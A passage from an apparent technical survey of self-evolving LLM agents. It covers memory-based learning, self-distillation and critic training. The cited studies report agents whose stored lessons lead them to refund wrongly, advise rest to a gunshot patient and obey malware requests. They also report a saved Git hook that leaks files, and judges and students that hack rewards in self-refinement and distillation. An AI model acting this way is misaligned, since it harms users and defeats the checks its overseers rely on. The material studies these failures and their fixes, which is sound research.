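The weights stayed the same, so the cause must lie in the prompt. The prompt gained both the memory and an instruction to use lessons from past successes to "help you complete the current task". That instruction alone might make a model more willing to comply, and the comparison doesn't separate its effect from the memory's.

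In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents collect lessons from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. Attack success rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks, by between 2 and 14 points. In a second experiment, they used a better control, replacing the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser requests without lessons, 51% with them and 38% with the extra instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%, so the longer prompt doesn't explain the effect.

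Zhao and colleagues also read the cases in which lessons turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these lessons were plain instructions for a task, such as opening a container and putting an object inside. Lessons from completed harmless tasks show an agent how to act but contain no examples of when to stop. Retrieving more of these lessons at once made GPT-4o less safe. In some cases, though, the agent had looked safe partly because a formatting problem kept it from carrying out the request, and the lesson only fixed that problem.

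Keeping only programs that score well doesn't prevent this damage. Shao and colleagues also tested AFlow, which uses scores to search for better ways to combine several model calls. Its best program wrote three solutions and chose among them. This raised the score on programming problems from 81.6% to 93.3%, but refusals of malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. For one request, two of the three solutions only simulated contacting an attacker's server. The third actually connected to it, and the selection step chose that one because it followed the request most fully.

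### Refunds and a gunshot wound

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which following past success leads to the wrong action. Each case gives the agent a record of earlier interactions, including how often each possible action satisfied the user, and then a new request. Because the researchers wrote the records, these cases test how models use lessons but not whether self-critique would produce such lessons.

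In one customer-service case, refunds have a 99.5% success rate in the record, and explaining company policy has a 2% success rate. When a customer asks about the exchange policy, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunds the customer's latest order. In a medical case, reassurance has a 99% success rate and sending people to the emergency room has 1%, because an earlier patient who was sent there turned out to be having a panic attack and complained. When the next patient has been shot in the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommends rest, water and steady breathing.

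The table shows how many responses a judge model marked as unsafe in one run, with ten cases in each setting.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
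| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

According to the paper's summary, leading models did what had worked before, even against the interests of users or businesses, in more than 60% of cases. The average in this run was 68%, but the rate was 35% for GPT-5 and 58% for Claude Sonnet 4. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current models.

Without a memory, none of the models gave an unsafe response. The service and medical prompts defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 whether or not there was a memory, so the goal alone didn't cause the bad decisions. The models also needed a record of which actions raised the score. However, the invented records are extreme, with a wrong action almost always succeeding and the right one almost always failing. Real histories would usually be more mixed, so the experiment shows that a memory can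 lead to unsafe decisions, but not how often.

Claude Sonnet 4 handled a similar gunshot case correctly. It told the patient to call emergency services and reasoned that the low ratings came from people who hadn't had a real emergency, a detail the success rates left out.

In another experiment, the agent built its own history over 100 rounds of customer service, with Qwen2.5-72B playing both the agent and the customer. After every ten rounds, the researchers gave the agent ten test requests. Its rate of unsafe responses was stable until round 60, when it jumped. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before the jump and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. This setup is closer to how a deployed agent would learn, but one run with ten requests per test isn't enough to show that such sudden jumps are typical.

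### How a lesson loses its conditions

Suppose a customer receives a broken lamp, gets a refund and rates the agent highly. The rating is fair and the refund was right. The damage can build up in four steps:

1. The agent stores the lesson "Refunds satisfy customers", without the broken lamp.
2. Another customer asks about exchanging a lamp. The program retrieves the lesson because the two requests are similar, without checking whether this lamp is broken.
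3. The agent gives a refund, and the customer is pleased.
4. The new rating becomes further evidence for the lesson. Since the agent no longer explains the policy, it never finds out that a clear explanation would also have worked.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the same loop, in which an agent stores highly rated attempts and later retrieves them by similarity. Ratings can also be missing from the people harmed most. Shao and colleagues point out that a patient who suffers serious harm after bad advice may never leave one.

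Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, write the usual rule for updating a memory as

M′ = M ∪ {(q, s) : r > δ}

where M is the memory, q is the task, s is the strategy the agent used, r is the reward and δ is a threshold. The rule sets a minimum for the reward but no limit on harm. They argue that in the extreme case, harmful shortcuts eventually fill the memory.

The rule alone doesn't guarantee that outcome. Shortcuts also have to pass the threshold more often than sound strategies do. Let x be the ratio of shortcuts to sound strategies in memory, a the share of shortcuts that pass and b the share of sound strategies that pass. If each generation of lessons comes from attempts that follow the previous generation, then

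x′ = x · a/b

If shortcuts pass 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and sound strategies pass 75% of the time (b = 0.75), the ratio of shortcuts to sound strategies grows by 20% per generation. A memory that starts with 5% shortcuts would have about 67% after 20 generations, even if every reward is accurate. If shortcuts pass less often than sound strategies, they die out.

Cheng and colleagues tested this kind of drift with harmless tasks in maths, science, coding and tool use, giving agents only accurate feedback on whether each answer was right. The agents still became less trustworthy overall, on measures including safety, truthfulness, privacy and fairness, although the pattern differed by subject.

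Inaccurate feedback makes the problem worse. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mixture of sound and misleading notes, then asked three related questions in a row. Many of the misleading notes leave out a condition. For example, they turn a user's consent to share data once into permanent permission. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers.

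By the third question, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice 80% of the time with memory and this feedback, 55% with memory alone and 21% with neither. For GPT-5, the feedback raised the rate from 59% to 78%. The benchmark's tool-use tasks are much weaker evidence about memory. On the third of those tasks, Qwen3-32B acted unsafely 89.2% of the time both with and without a memory, so the memory can't have made it unsafe.

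A lesson can also outlast the bad request that produced it. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures as reusable skills. In one example, a user asks the agent to write a Git hook (a script that the version-control tool Git runs automatically) that sends local settings files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard hooks, and the agent installs the one that leaks the files.

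Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm on harmless tasks in a new session. Unlike Shao and colleagues' coding agent, these agents had learned from malicious tasks, which made up half of the total.

### When a rewrite erases the memory

A memory can also get worse by losing useful content. Some agents rewrite their whole memory after each task, and each rewrite can drop lessons the agent has learned. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, which introduced ACE, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this loss *context collapse*. They observed it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps a running document of strategies, on tasks that involved using everyday apps.

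After 60 steps, the document had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the document in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, which was lower than the 63.7% scored by an agent with no document. This single case doesn't show how often such collapses occur. Unlike the failure with the refund lesson, this kind can happen without a misleading reward, when the model writes a summary that is too short.

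ACE avoids the full rewrite by storing lessons as separate items. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. The model proposes small additions, and ordinary code merges them into the list and removes near-duplicates, so one bad edit can't replace the whole list. On agent tasks, ACE beat the comparison methods by 10.6% on average, with the same model acting, reflecting and editing.

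But storing lessons as separate items preserves false ones as well as true ones. If a refund earned a high rating, the agent would wrongly count the lesson behind it as helpful. ACE's edits also lowered accuracy on the chatbot-ranking task described earlier, so keeping the details isn't enough if the lessons are bad. Long lists also have drawbacks. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) argues that earlier methods favour either short or long contexts regardless of the task, and has an agent learn to manage its context instead. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens.

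### Higher scores for the same essays

Reward hacking can occur within a single conversation, before an agent stores any lessons. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy revised it. The two copies repeated this five times. Human readers scored the essays using the same criteria, and no reader saw two versions of the same essay.

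With GPT-3.5, the scores the model gave rose well above those given by humans, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but they disagreed on depth, detail and style. The weights never changed, so the only optimisation was the author's attempt to satisfy the judge.

A third copy of GPT-3.5, which was given one essay at a time without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the conversation seems to have distorted the judge's scoring. The judge may have scored essays higher because the conversation showed that the author had followed its advice. But the gap was statistically significant only when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts. There was no clear gap when the judge saw more drafts than the author, which counts against this explanation. Pan and colleagues suggest that the two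 copies misread the criteria in the same way when they share a context. With only 23 essays per condition, the lack of a clear gap in the other conditions could also be due to chance.

The effect was weaker in GPT-4, whose later drafts did improve according to the human readers. The experiment suggests using a fresh judge that can't see the conversation. But that judge never guided the revisions, so its scores might also have become inflated if the author had been revising to raise them.

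### What the repairs left undone

The simplest fix is to tell the agent not to trust its memory too much. Shao and colleagues prompted the agent to treat memories as reference only and to decide independently.

| Measure | No memory | Memory | Memory with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Unsafe responses in the written cases, average | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

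The prompt restored just over a quarter of the lost refusals. It's easy to add and caused no measurable drop in performance, since the coding agent still solved 60% of the software issues. But in the written cases, the agents still put past success first about half the time.

Storing examples of refusals has a larger effect. When Zhao and colleagues added refusals of harmful requests to GPT-4o's memory, they prevented much of the rise in attack success. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks because it refused too often.

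Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for correcting misleading notes and web search to check them. On the first advice question, this cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe answers from 67% to 19%, while a safety prompt reduced them only to 46%. Even with the tool, biased feedback raised the rate to 30% by the third question, and most models got worse at spotting misleading notes over the rounds. On the tool-use tasks, where agents could correct notes but not search the web, the improvement was usually small. Outside evidence may therefore account for much of the benefit, although the tasks differ in other ways.

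TAME tries to give each memory the right share of the credit. After a task, a model estimates how much each retrieved memory contributed to the result, and the memory's usefulness Q changes to

Q′ = Q + αc(r − Q)

where c is the estimated contribution, r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and α sets the size of the update. A memory that caused a failure loses more than one that had little influence. However, r still measures only success, so a harmful shortcut that works becomes more likely to be reused. TAME relies on a written warning attached to each memory to make the agent cautious, and the agent can ignore the warning. Cheng and colleagues report a gain of 14.6 points in maths accuracy over the best existing method with GPT-5.2, but describe its trustworthiness only as "competitive".

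Mao and colleagues' SafeEvolve checks a skill before saving it and again when the agent uses it. A critic reads the new skill and its history and marks unsafe passages. Another component can delete or narrow those passages but can't add text. The system then favours highly useful, low-risk skills and retires those that repeatedly lead to harm. In the new session, SafeEvolve cut the rate of harm from 21.3% to 4.0%.

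The deletions also removed steps that later tasks needed. A second version accepts an edit only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks. It cut harm by 16 points and kept the success rate within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's.

In the model of shortcuts above, even a weak check can reverse the drift. If a critic rejects one shortcut in five and no sound strategies, a falls from 0.9 to 0.72, which is below b. But this only works if the critic can recognise a shortcut. A critic can find and delete the unsafe step in a hook that sends private files to a stranger, but lessons like "Open the cabinet and put the object inside" and "Refunds satisfy customers" contain no unsafe step. Whether these lessons cause harm depends on the next request, so checking them when the agent stores them can't be enough.

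Deleting a memory undoes its effects, but changes to the weights are harder to undo unless someone has kept a copy of the old model. Shao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero, in which a model trains on coding problems it sets itself. After this training, one seven-billion-parameter model responded safely to 59.5% of harmful requests, down from 64.0%. Further training on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour raised the share to only 62.75%.

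## SDPO and RLTF: turning written feedback into weight updates

A stored lesson helps only while it is in the prompt. Training could put its content into the weights instead, but GRPO uses only scores. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from January 2026, and reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), from February 2026, use text as well as scores. A model often does better when its prompt includes feedback on an earlier attempt, and both methods train it to do as well without the feedback.

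The *student* is the model with only the task in its prompt, and the *teacher* is the same model with feedback added to the prompt. Training the student to imitate the teacher is called *self-distillation*, since distillation means training one model to imitate another.

### Rereading an attempt with feedback in view

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced SDPO, which works as follows:

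1. The student attempts a task several times.
2. A program collects feedback on each attempt. This can be an error message, a successful attempt from the same group, or both.
3. The model processes the original attempt again with the feedback in its prompt. It writes nothing new, but at each position it gives a probability for every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards these.

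The signal for a token is

s = log p(token | task, feedback, earlier tokens) − log p(token | task, earlier tokens)

Each token's training signal is the log ratio of its probability with the feedback to its probability without it. This signal replaces the advantage in GRPO. If a token has probability 0.5 without the feedback and 0.1 with it, the signal is log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61, and training makes the token less likely.

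In the date example, suppose the agent wrote the format string %m/%d/%Y, where %m stands for the month, and the feedback is the failed test. The probabilities might look like this:

| Token | Without feedback | With feedback | SDPO signal | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The command that opens the file | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 | −0.82 |
| "m", as the first part of the date | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −0.82 |
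| "d" in the same place, which the agent didn't write | 0.40 | 0.85 | +0.75 | none |

Unlike GRPO, SDPO barely changes the probability of the sensible command and raises the probability of the right token, even though the agent never wrote that token. It can also learn when every attempt fails, as long as there is some feedback.

SDPO uses the change in the model's predictions in place of a written diagnosis, and this signal can be quite precise. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The signal was close to zero for most of the code and concentrated on the part that set the end of the range.

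However, the signal measures how the feedback changes the model's predictions, and that change may have little to do with what caused the failure. If the feedback wrongly blames the date library, self-distillation penalizes the tokens that import it, turning one false sentence into many wrong token-level updates.

### How much SDPO gained

The main test used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback came from the program that ran the tests, so it was based on known correct outputs rather than a model's opinion. Qwen3-8B improved from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. The held-out tests seem to have covered the same problems used in training, so these scores are weak evidence of performance on new problems.

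Hübotter and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct on science questions and on choosing the right call to a software tool. These tasks give no written feedback, so the teacher saw one of the model's own successful attempts instead. The true answer affected training indirectly, by determining which attempts counted as successful. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Most of that lead comes from Olmo3 on chemistry, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. Across the other nine combinations of model and task, SDPO's average lead was about one point, and GRPO scored higher in three.

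To find out why SDPO helped on the coding problems, the researchers averaged its signal over each attempt, so that every token in the attempt got the same value, as in GRPO. This version beat GRPO, and the full version beat both. So the written feedback seems to help both by improving the overall judgement of an attempt and by showing which tokens to change.

The speed at which the teacher's weights changed also mattered. A teacher that changed as fast as the student reached at most 36.1% before training broke down. A frozen teacher reached 48.8%, and two that changed slowly reached 49.3% and 50.6%, so most of the benefit came from preventing rapid changes in the teacher.

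The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback. SDPO's advantage shrank on smaller models, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO.

In another experiment, SDPO trained Qwen3-8B on one problem at a time, allowing a comparison of storing feedback in the weights with keeping it in the prompt. On nine very hard coding problems, each with five runs, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases. Repeated sampling without feedback succeeded in 41.5%, and keeping the feedback in a growing conversation succeeded in 35.6%. The conversation filled the context window after about 1,000 attempts, and the program then dropped the oldest feedback. For most of the hard problems in this experiment, the teacher's own solutions all failed at first, but its token-level corrections were still good enough for the student to improve step by step.

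None of these experiments involved long agent runs, which Hübotter and colleagues leave for future work.

### RLTF: train on the revision, or predict the critique

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses written critiques, which are closer to what Reflexion produces. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, criticised Llama-3.1-8B's attempts, so this isn't self-critique. For maths and logic, the critic's prompt included the problem and the attempt but not the answer. Known answers determined the rewards.

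The first method, RLTF-SD, trains on revised answers. The student writes an answer, receives the critique and writes a revision. Training then makes the revision more probable as a response to the original task without the critique. The revision's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts.

This baseline solves a problem with GRPO's usual comparison. Suppose two of eight first attempts pass and every revision passes. If the algorithm compared the revisions with one another, each would get an advantage of zero, just when the critiques were working best. Comparing them with the first attempts, whose average reward was 0.25, gives each revision an advantage of +0.75.

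The second method, RLTF-FM, trains the student to predict the critique. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, it minimises

−log p(critique | task, attempt)

One reason learning to write criticism may improve the first answer is that every failed attempt supplies text to learn from, while rewards may be rare. On a maze task, the student initially earned a reward on only 3.4% of attempts. Song and colleagues show in a simplified model that predicting critiques can change internal features that rare rewards hardly affect, but they don't prove that this raises the reward.

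The table shows scores on the first attempt, without a critique:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (mazes) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench (stories, scored 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
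| WritingBench (scored 1 to 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on puzzles but modest on competition maths, with a lead over GRPO of about half a problem on AIME. Creative writing has no true answers, so a model judged the results. The same trained model improved far more on LitBench, which it had trained for, than on WritingBench, where GPT-4.1 Mini was the judge. WritingBench covers more kinds of writing, which could explain some of the gap, but some of the LitBench gain may come from learning one judge's preferences.

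Including critiques during training didn't by itself improve the student's first attempts. A student trained with GRPO on two-turn conversations solved 63.6% of the logic puzzles after a critique but only 35.2% on the first try, slightly fewer than with ordinary GRPO. Replacing the critiques with a bare "correct" or "incorrect" also made RLTF-SD worse, so the content of the critiques mattered.

The critiques sometimes included the solution. In one maze, the student decided that no route existed, and the critique listed the route cell by cell. In a maths problem, the critique gave the correct final sum. The experiments therefore partly measure what a small model can learn from a large one. The comparisons don't include a student trained directly on the large model's solutions, which would have shown how much the explanations added.

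### A self-critique that starts from the answer

*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to self-critique. In SDPO, as the student improves, feedback changes its predictions less, and the teacher becomes worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones. The paper's method, VPD, addresses this by training the teacher too. It adds up the token signals over an attempt and trains the teacher to give successful attempts a high total and failed ones a low total. After each batch, the student learns from the teacher as in SDPO, and every fifth batch also updates the teacher.

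In the self-critique experiment, the model read its own failed attempt at a multiple-choice science question and the letter of the correct answer. It then wrote two or three sentences on what had gone wrong, after being told not to simply state the answer. The table compares using these critiques as feedback with using one of the model's own successful attempts, averaged over four sciences.

| Method and feedback | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
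|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.6% | 47.9% |
| GRPO, scores only | 69.8% | 73.1% |
| SDPO, successful attempt | 66.3% | 74.4% |
| SDPO, self-critique | 67.5% | 74.9% |
| VPD, successful attempt | 74.3% | 77.2% |
| VPD, self-critique | 72.0% | 78.1% |

Using self-critique as feedback worked about as well as using a successful attempt, and self-critique is available even when every attempt fails. VPD beat GRPO with either kind of feedback, but took 30% to 55% longer to run than SDPO.

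This critique relies on outside evidence, although Li and colleagues call it autonomous. The model is given the correct letter and only has to explain the gap between that letter and its attempt, so it doesn't have to detect the error or find the right answer itself. Even a false explanation can steer the student towards the correct letter. The experiment doesn't include a version without the letter, which would test whether the model's own judgement is a good enough signal. VPD also trains the model to use critiques but not to write better ones, whereas ICRL and RetroAgent train the critic based on how its critiques affect later attempts.

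### Adding the critique to the advantage

A simpler way to use criticism is to keep GRPO's advantage and adjust it at each step:

A′ = A + λu

Here u is the critic's mark for a step, such as +1 for a helpful step and −1 for a harmful one, and λ sets how much the mark counts. In the failed date attempt, A is −0.82. With λ = 0.3, opening the file gets −0.52 and choosing the month-first parser gets −1.12.

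Compared with distillation, this method uses very little of the critic's information. The mark shows that a step was bad but not what the agent should have done, so it can't raise the probability of a day-first parser that the agent never wrote. But the reward still limits the critic's influence. With λ = 0.3, no mark can turn a penalty of −0.82 into a bonus. Opening the file therefore still gets a penalty, and a λ large enough to fix that would also let a mistaken critic give the wrong parser a bonus. SDPO has no such limit, because its basic objective doesn't include the reward.

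In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) use marks of this kind to shift credit from bad steps to good ones within an attempt. They studied agents that have to ask for information, such as a doctor questioning a simulated patient. Training on final outcomes raised the doctor's score from 41.25 to 61.00 but made it rely less on the patient's replies. Replacing every reply with "Unknown" lowered the score by 10.75 points before training but by only 5.50 afterwards. The agent was bad at using the replies, so good questions earned little reward. It therefore asked few of them, which gave it little chance to learn to use the replies.

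AReW can mark a question as useful if the simulated patient's reply contains new information, which requires neither the correct diagnosis nor a written explanation. Across nine tasks, the method raised final performance by up to 60 points. Unlike most of the SDPO and RLTF experiments, these are multi-turn agent tasks, so a crude mark on the right step may be enough for some agents.

Using SDPO's token signal as u has worked less well. Li and colleagues added it to GRPO's advantage and got 58.8% on the science questions with Qwen3-1.7B and 69.1% with Qwen3-8B, lower than either method alone. They suspect the scales don't match, since a log-ratio is unbounded. But Hübotter and colleagues found that a mixture with 90% of the weight on GRPO's advantage helped Qwen3-0.6B and only slightly hurt larger models.

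### A better teacher can still make the student worse

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that moving the student towards a better teacher isn't always safe. Their counterexample, illustrated by the probabilities below, has three possible actions: excellent, mediocre and bad.

| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | After an SDPO-style step | After a DistIL-style step |
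|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Expected reward | | 0.425 | 0.605 | 0.402 | 0.443 |

The teacher is clearly better on average, yet the SDPO-style step lowers the student's expected reward. SDPO minimises the divergence

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the student's distribution and q the teacher's. An idealised step on this objective, with step size 0.1, makes the new probabilities proportional to p^0.9 q^0.1. The teacher almost never picks the mediocre action, so the step cuts that action sharply. Most of the freed probability goes to the bad action, because the student already chose it four times as often as the excellent one.

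Repeated steps towards a fixed teacher would eventually reach the teacher's 0.605. But in SDPO the teacher usually changes with the student, so a bad step can also affect the next target. The proof concerns idealised updates and shows only that SDPO's objective doesn't guarantee improvement. It doesn't show how often real training goes wrong this way.

The second objection is that SDPO compares student and teacher at each token but doesn't account for how that token affects later ones. Suppose both give the same probability to printing a single row of the file and disagree only about the month-first parser that follows. The update makes the parser less likely but doesn't change the probability of printing only one row. In a two-step example, Agrawal and colleagues show that this kind of update gets stuck at an expected reward of 1/3, whereas accounting for later disagreement would give 2/5.

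Their remedy, DistIL, changes both parts. It minimises the cross-entropy −Σ q log p, where p is the student's distribution and q is the teacher's. A small idealised step changes p to approximately 0.9p + 0.1q. This moves the student straight towards the teacher, so the expected reward rises whenever the teacher's is higher. DistIL also makes a token less likely if it leads to text where student and teacher disagree strongly. The guarantee still assumes that feedback improves the teacher, but a false diagnosis may not. It also covers only a single small step and assumes that the states the student reaches stay fixed.

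Agrawal and colleagues tested DistIL with three kinds of feedback:

- On science questions, the feedback was the model's own successful attempts, which the answer key had identified. Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO.
- On LiveCodeBench, it was the output of running the tests. The scores were 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%.
- On 738 very hard maths problems, it was the reference solution. GRPO learned nothing, because no attempt succeeded. On AIME 2025, DistIL beat the next-best method by 3.8 points with a four-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points with Qwen3-8B.

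The improvement over SDPO is consistent but small, at least on coding, so the theoretical flaws may not cost much in practice.

### Gains that depend on the task

SDPO beat GRPO on LiveCodeBench by 7.6 points in the original paper and 6.2 in the DistIL experiments, but by only 1.7 in Li and colleagues' experiments, where GRPO's own score was higher.

SDPO did worse on maths. Its performance collapsed when Qwen3-8B was trained on competition problems with its own successful attempts as feedback. VPD delayed the collapse, but GRPO did best, reaching 83.8% on MATH-500. With a base model not trained to follow instructions, SDPO fell to 0% on science questions within a few training steps, while VPD reached 64.0% and GRPO 74.5%. A model that can't use feedback is a poor teacher, and on maths, copying a slightly wrong intermediate step may ruin the rest of the solution.

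*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found no advantage for SDPO or RLTF-FM over GRPO. Averaged over eight maths, science and reasoning tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.8% with SDPO, 39.1% with RLTF-FM, 39.6% with GRPO and 46.3% with MulFeRL's own method. That method uses feedback only when every attempt at a problem fails, and the feedback provider receives the attempts and their grades. The model then tries again, and training uses the new attempts only if some of them pass, a condition similar to GEPA's score gate. The researchers were promoting a competing method, but the near tie among the other three doesn't favour MulFeRL.

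### High marks for repetitive text

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) identifies a further risk. It studies distillation from a separate teacher, without feedback or self-critique, but the signal has the same form as SDPO's: the teacher's log-probability for each token the student wrote, minus the student's own.

In one setting, Qwen3-4B was the teacher and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base was the student, and the task was solving maths problems. The training loss fell smoothly, and the student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%. But by the end of training, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's responses hit the limit only 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive.

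The cause was visible before training began. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's responses by their average advantage under the teacher's signal. The top tenth were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. Presumably, once a text starts repeating itself, the next repetition is easy to predict, so even a good teacher gives it a high probability. Training used the teacher's probabilities as the reward, and the student learned to hack that reward by producing text that the teacher would never have started itself.

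A teacher that had started from the same model as its student did not have this flaw. It gave higher advantages to correct, shorter answers, and the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. In the failing setting, ignoring responses that reached the length limit raised average accuracy on four contests from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though this left only about a tenth of the responses to learn from. Starting from a student that had already trained on worked solutions raised the average to 16.4%.

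These results don't show that SDPO has the same problem. Its teacher has the same or nearly the same weights as the student and also sees feedback, and models trained with SDPO wrote answers less than a third as long, on average, as those trained with GRPO. But a teacher that writes well can still be bad at evaluating text it didn't write, and Cui and colleagues' ranking can check for this before training with little compute.

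## ICRL and RetroAgent: training the critic together with the agent

Much of the feedback in the SDPO and RLTF experiments came from test results, known answers or a fixed critic. A fixed critic, like RuHarness's frozen criteria, can go out of date as the agent changes. The agent can also come to depend on critiques, like the RLTF student that solved far more logic puzzles after a critique than on its first try.

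*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) tested whether a critic goes out of date. Its method, Caddie, trains a critic to advise an agent whose weights stay fixed. The agent, Qwen3-4B, answered MuSiQue questions, which require combining facts from several passages. Reinforcement learning had already raised its score from 21.6% to 49.7%. A critic trained with the original agent added only 2.0 points to the improved agent's score (within the margin of error), while one trained with the improved agent added 13.9. When the agent had to search Wikipedia instead of 20 supplied passages, the older critic did at least as well as the newer one (24.4% and 23.4%, compared with 19.7% without a critic). However, this comparison was less favourable to the newer critic because it had trained only on supplied passages.

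ICRL and RetroAgent use the same weights for the agent and the critic, so training can improve both.

### One model in two roles

In May 2026, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ICRL*, proposed a way to train a model to criticise its own attempts and then to succeed without the criticism. The model acts as the *solver* with one prompt and as the critic with another. Training works as follows:

1. The solver attempts a task eight times.
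2. After each failure, the critic reads the attempt and its reward and writes a few short tips.
3. The environment resets, and the solver tries again with the tips in its prompt.
4. The critique earns a reward of 1 if the retry succeeds. Otherwise it earns r(τ′) − r(τ), the retry's reward minus the first attempt's.
5. Training updates the shared weights using the first attempts, the critiques and the retries.

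In one ALFWorld example, the solver had to cool an apple and put it in the microwave, but it tried to cool the apple at the sink. The critic advised using the fridge instead. It also advised putting the apple inside the fridge and taking it out again, which was probably unnecessary because ALFWorld has a single command for cooling an object with an appliance. Its advice not to cool an apple that was already cold didn't apply, since the solver hadn't cooled the apple yet. One useful detail was enough for the retry to succeed, as in Reflexion's desk lamp example, so the critique received the full reward.

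### Learning from the retry without the critique

A successful retry shows the solver what to do, but the solver wrote it with advice that it won't have later. ICRL therefore removes the critique from the prompt before training on the retry, and multiplies each token's update by

w = p(token | task, earlier tokens) / p(token | task, critique, earlier tokens)

with w capped at 2. In the date example, the weights for a successful retry might be:

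| Token | Without critique | With critique | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command that opens the file | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| "d", as the first part of the date | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| The start of a search for numbers above 12 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The solver learns least from the tokens that depended most on the critique. SDPO does nearly the opposite, since its training signal is strongest where feedback changes the model's predictions most.

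The ratio comes from *importance sampling*, a standard correction for learning about one distribution from samples of another. If the correction were exact, critiques would make rare successes more frequent but reduce the weight of each, leaving the average direction of an ordinary policy-gradient update unchanged. Suppose the solver passes a task on 1% of its attempts. A group of eight attempts contains a pass only about 8% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸), so GRPO usually gives no learning signal. If critiques raise the success rate to 50%, most groups contain a pass, but the average weight of a pass is 0.02. ICRL only approximates this correction because it weights each token separately and caps the weights.

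The average weight started below 1 and rose during training. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the solver was learning the critic's corrections. The weight would also rise if the critiques had less effect on the solver, because the two probabilities would then be closer.

ICRL also calculates advantages separately for the solver and the critic, so it compares each critique only with other critiques. Suppose five of eight first attempts pass, and one of the three retries passes. The 11 solver attempts have an average reward of 0.55, and the three critiques have an average of 0.33. If the algorithm pooled them, the average would be 0.50, and a typical critique would get a negative advantage only because criticising is harder than solving.

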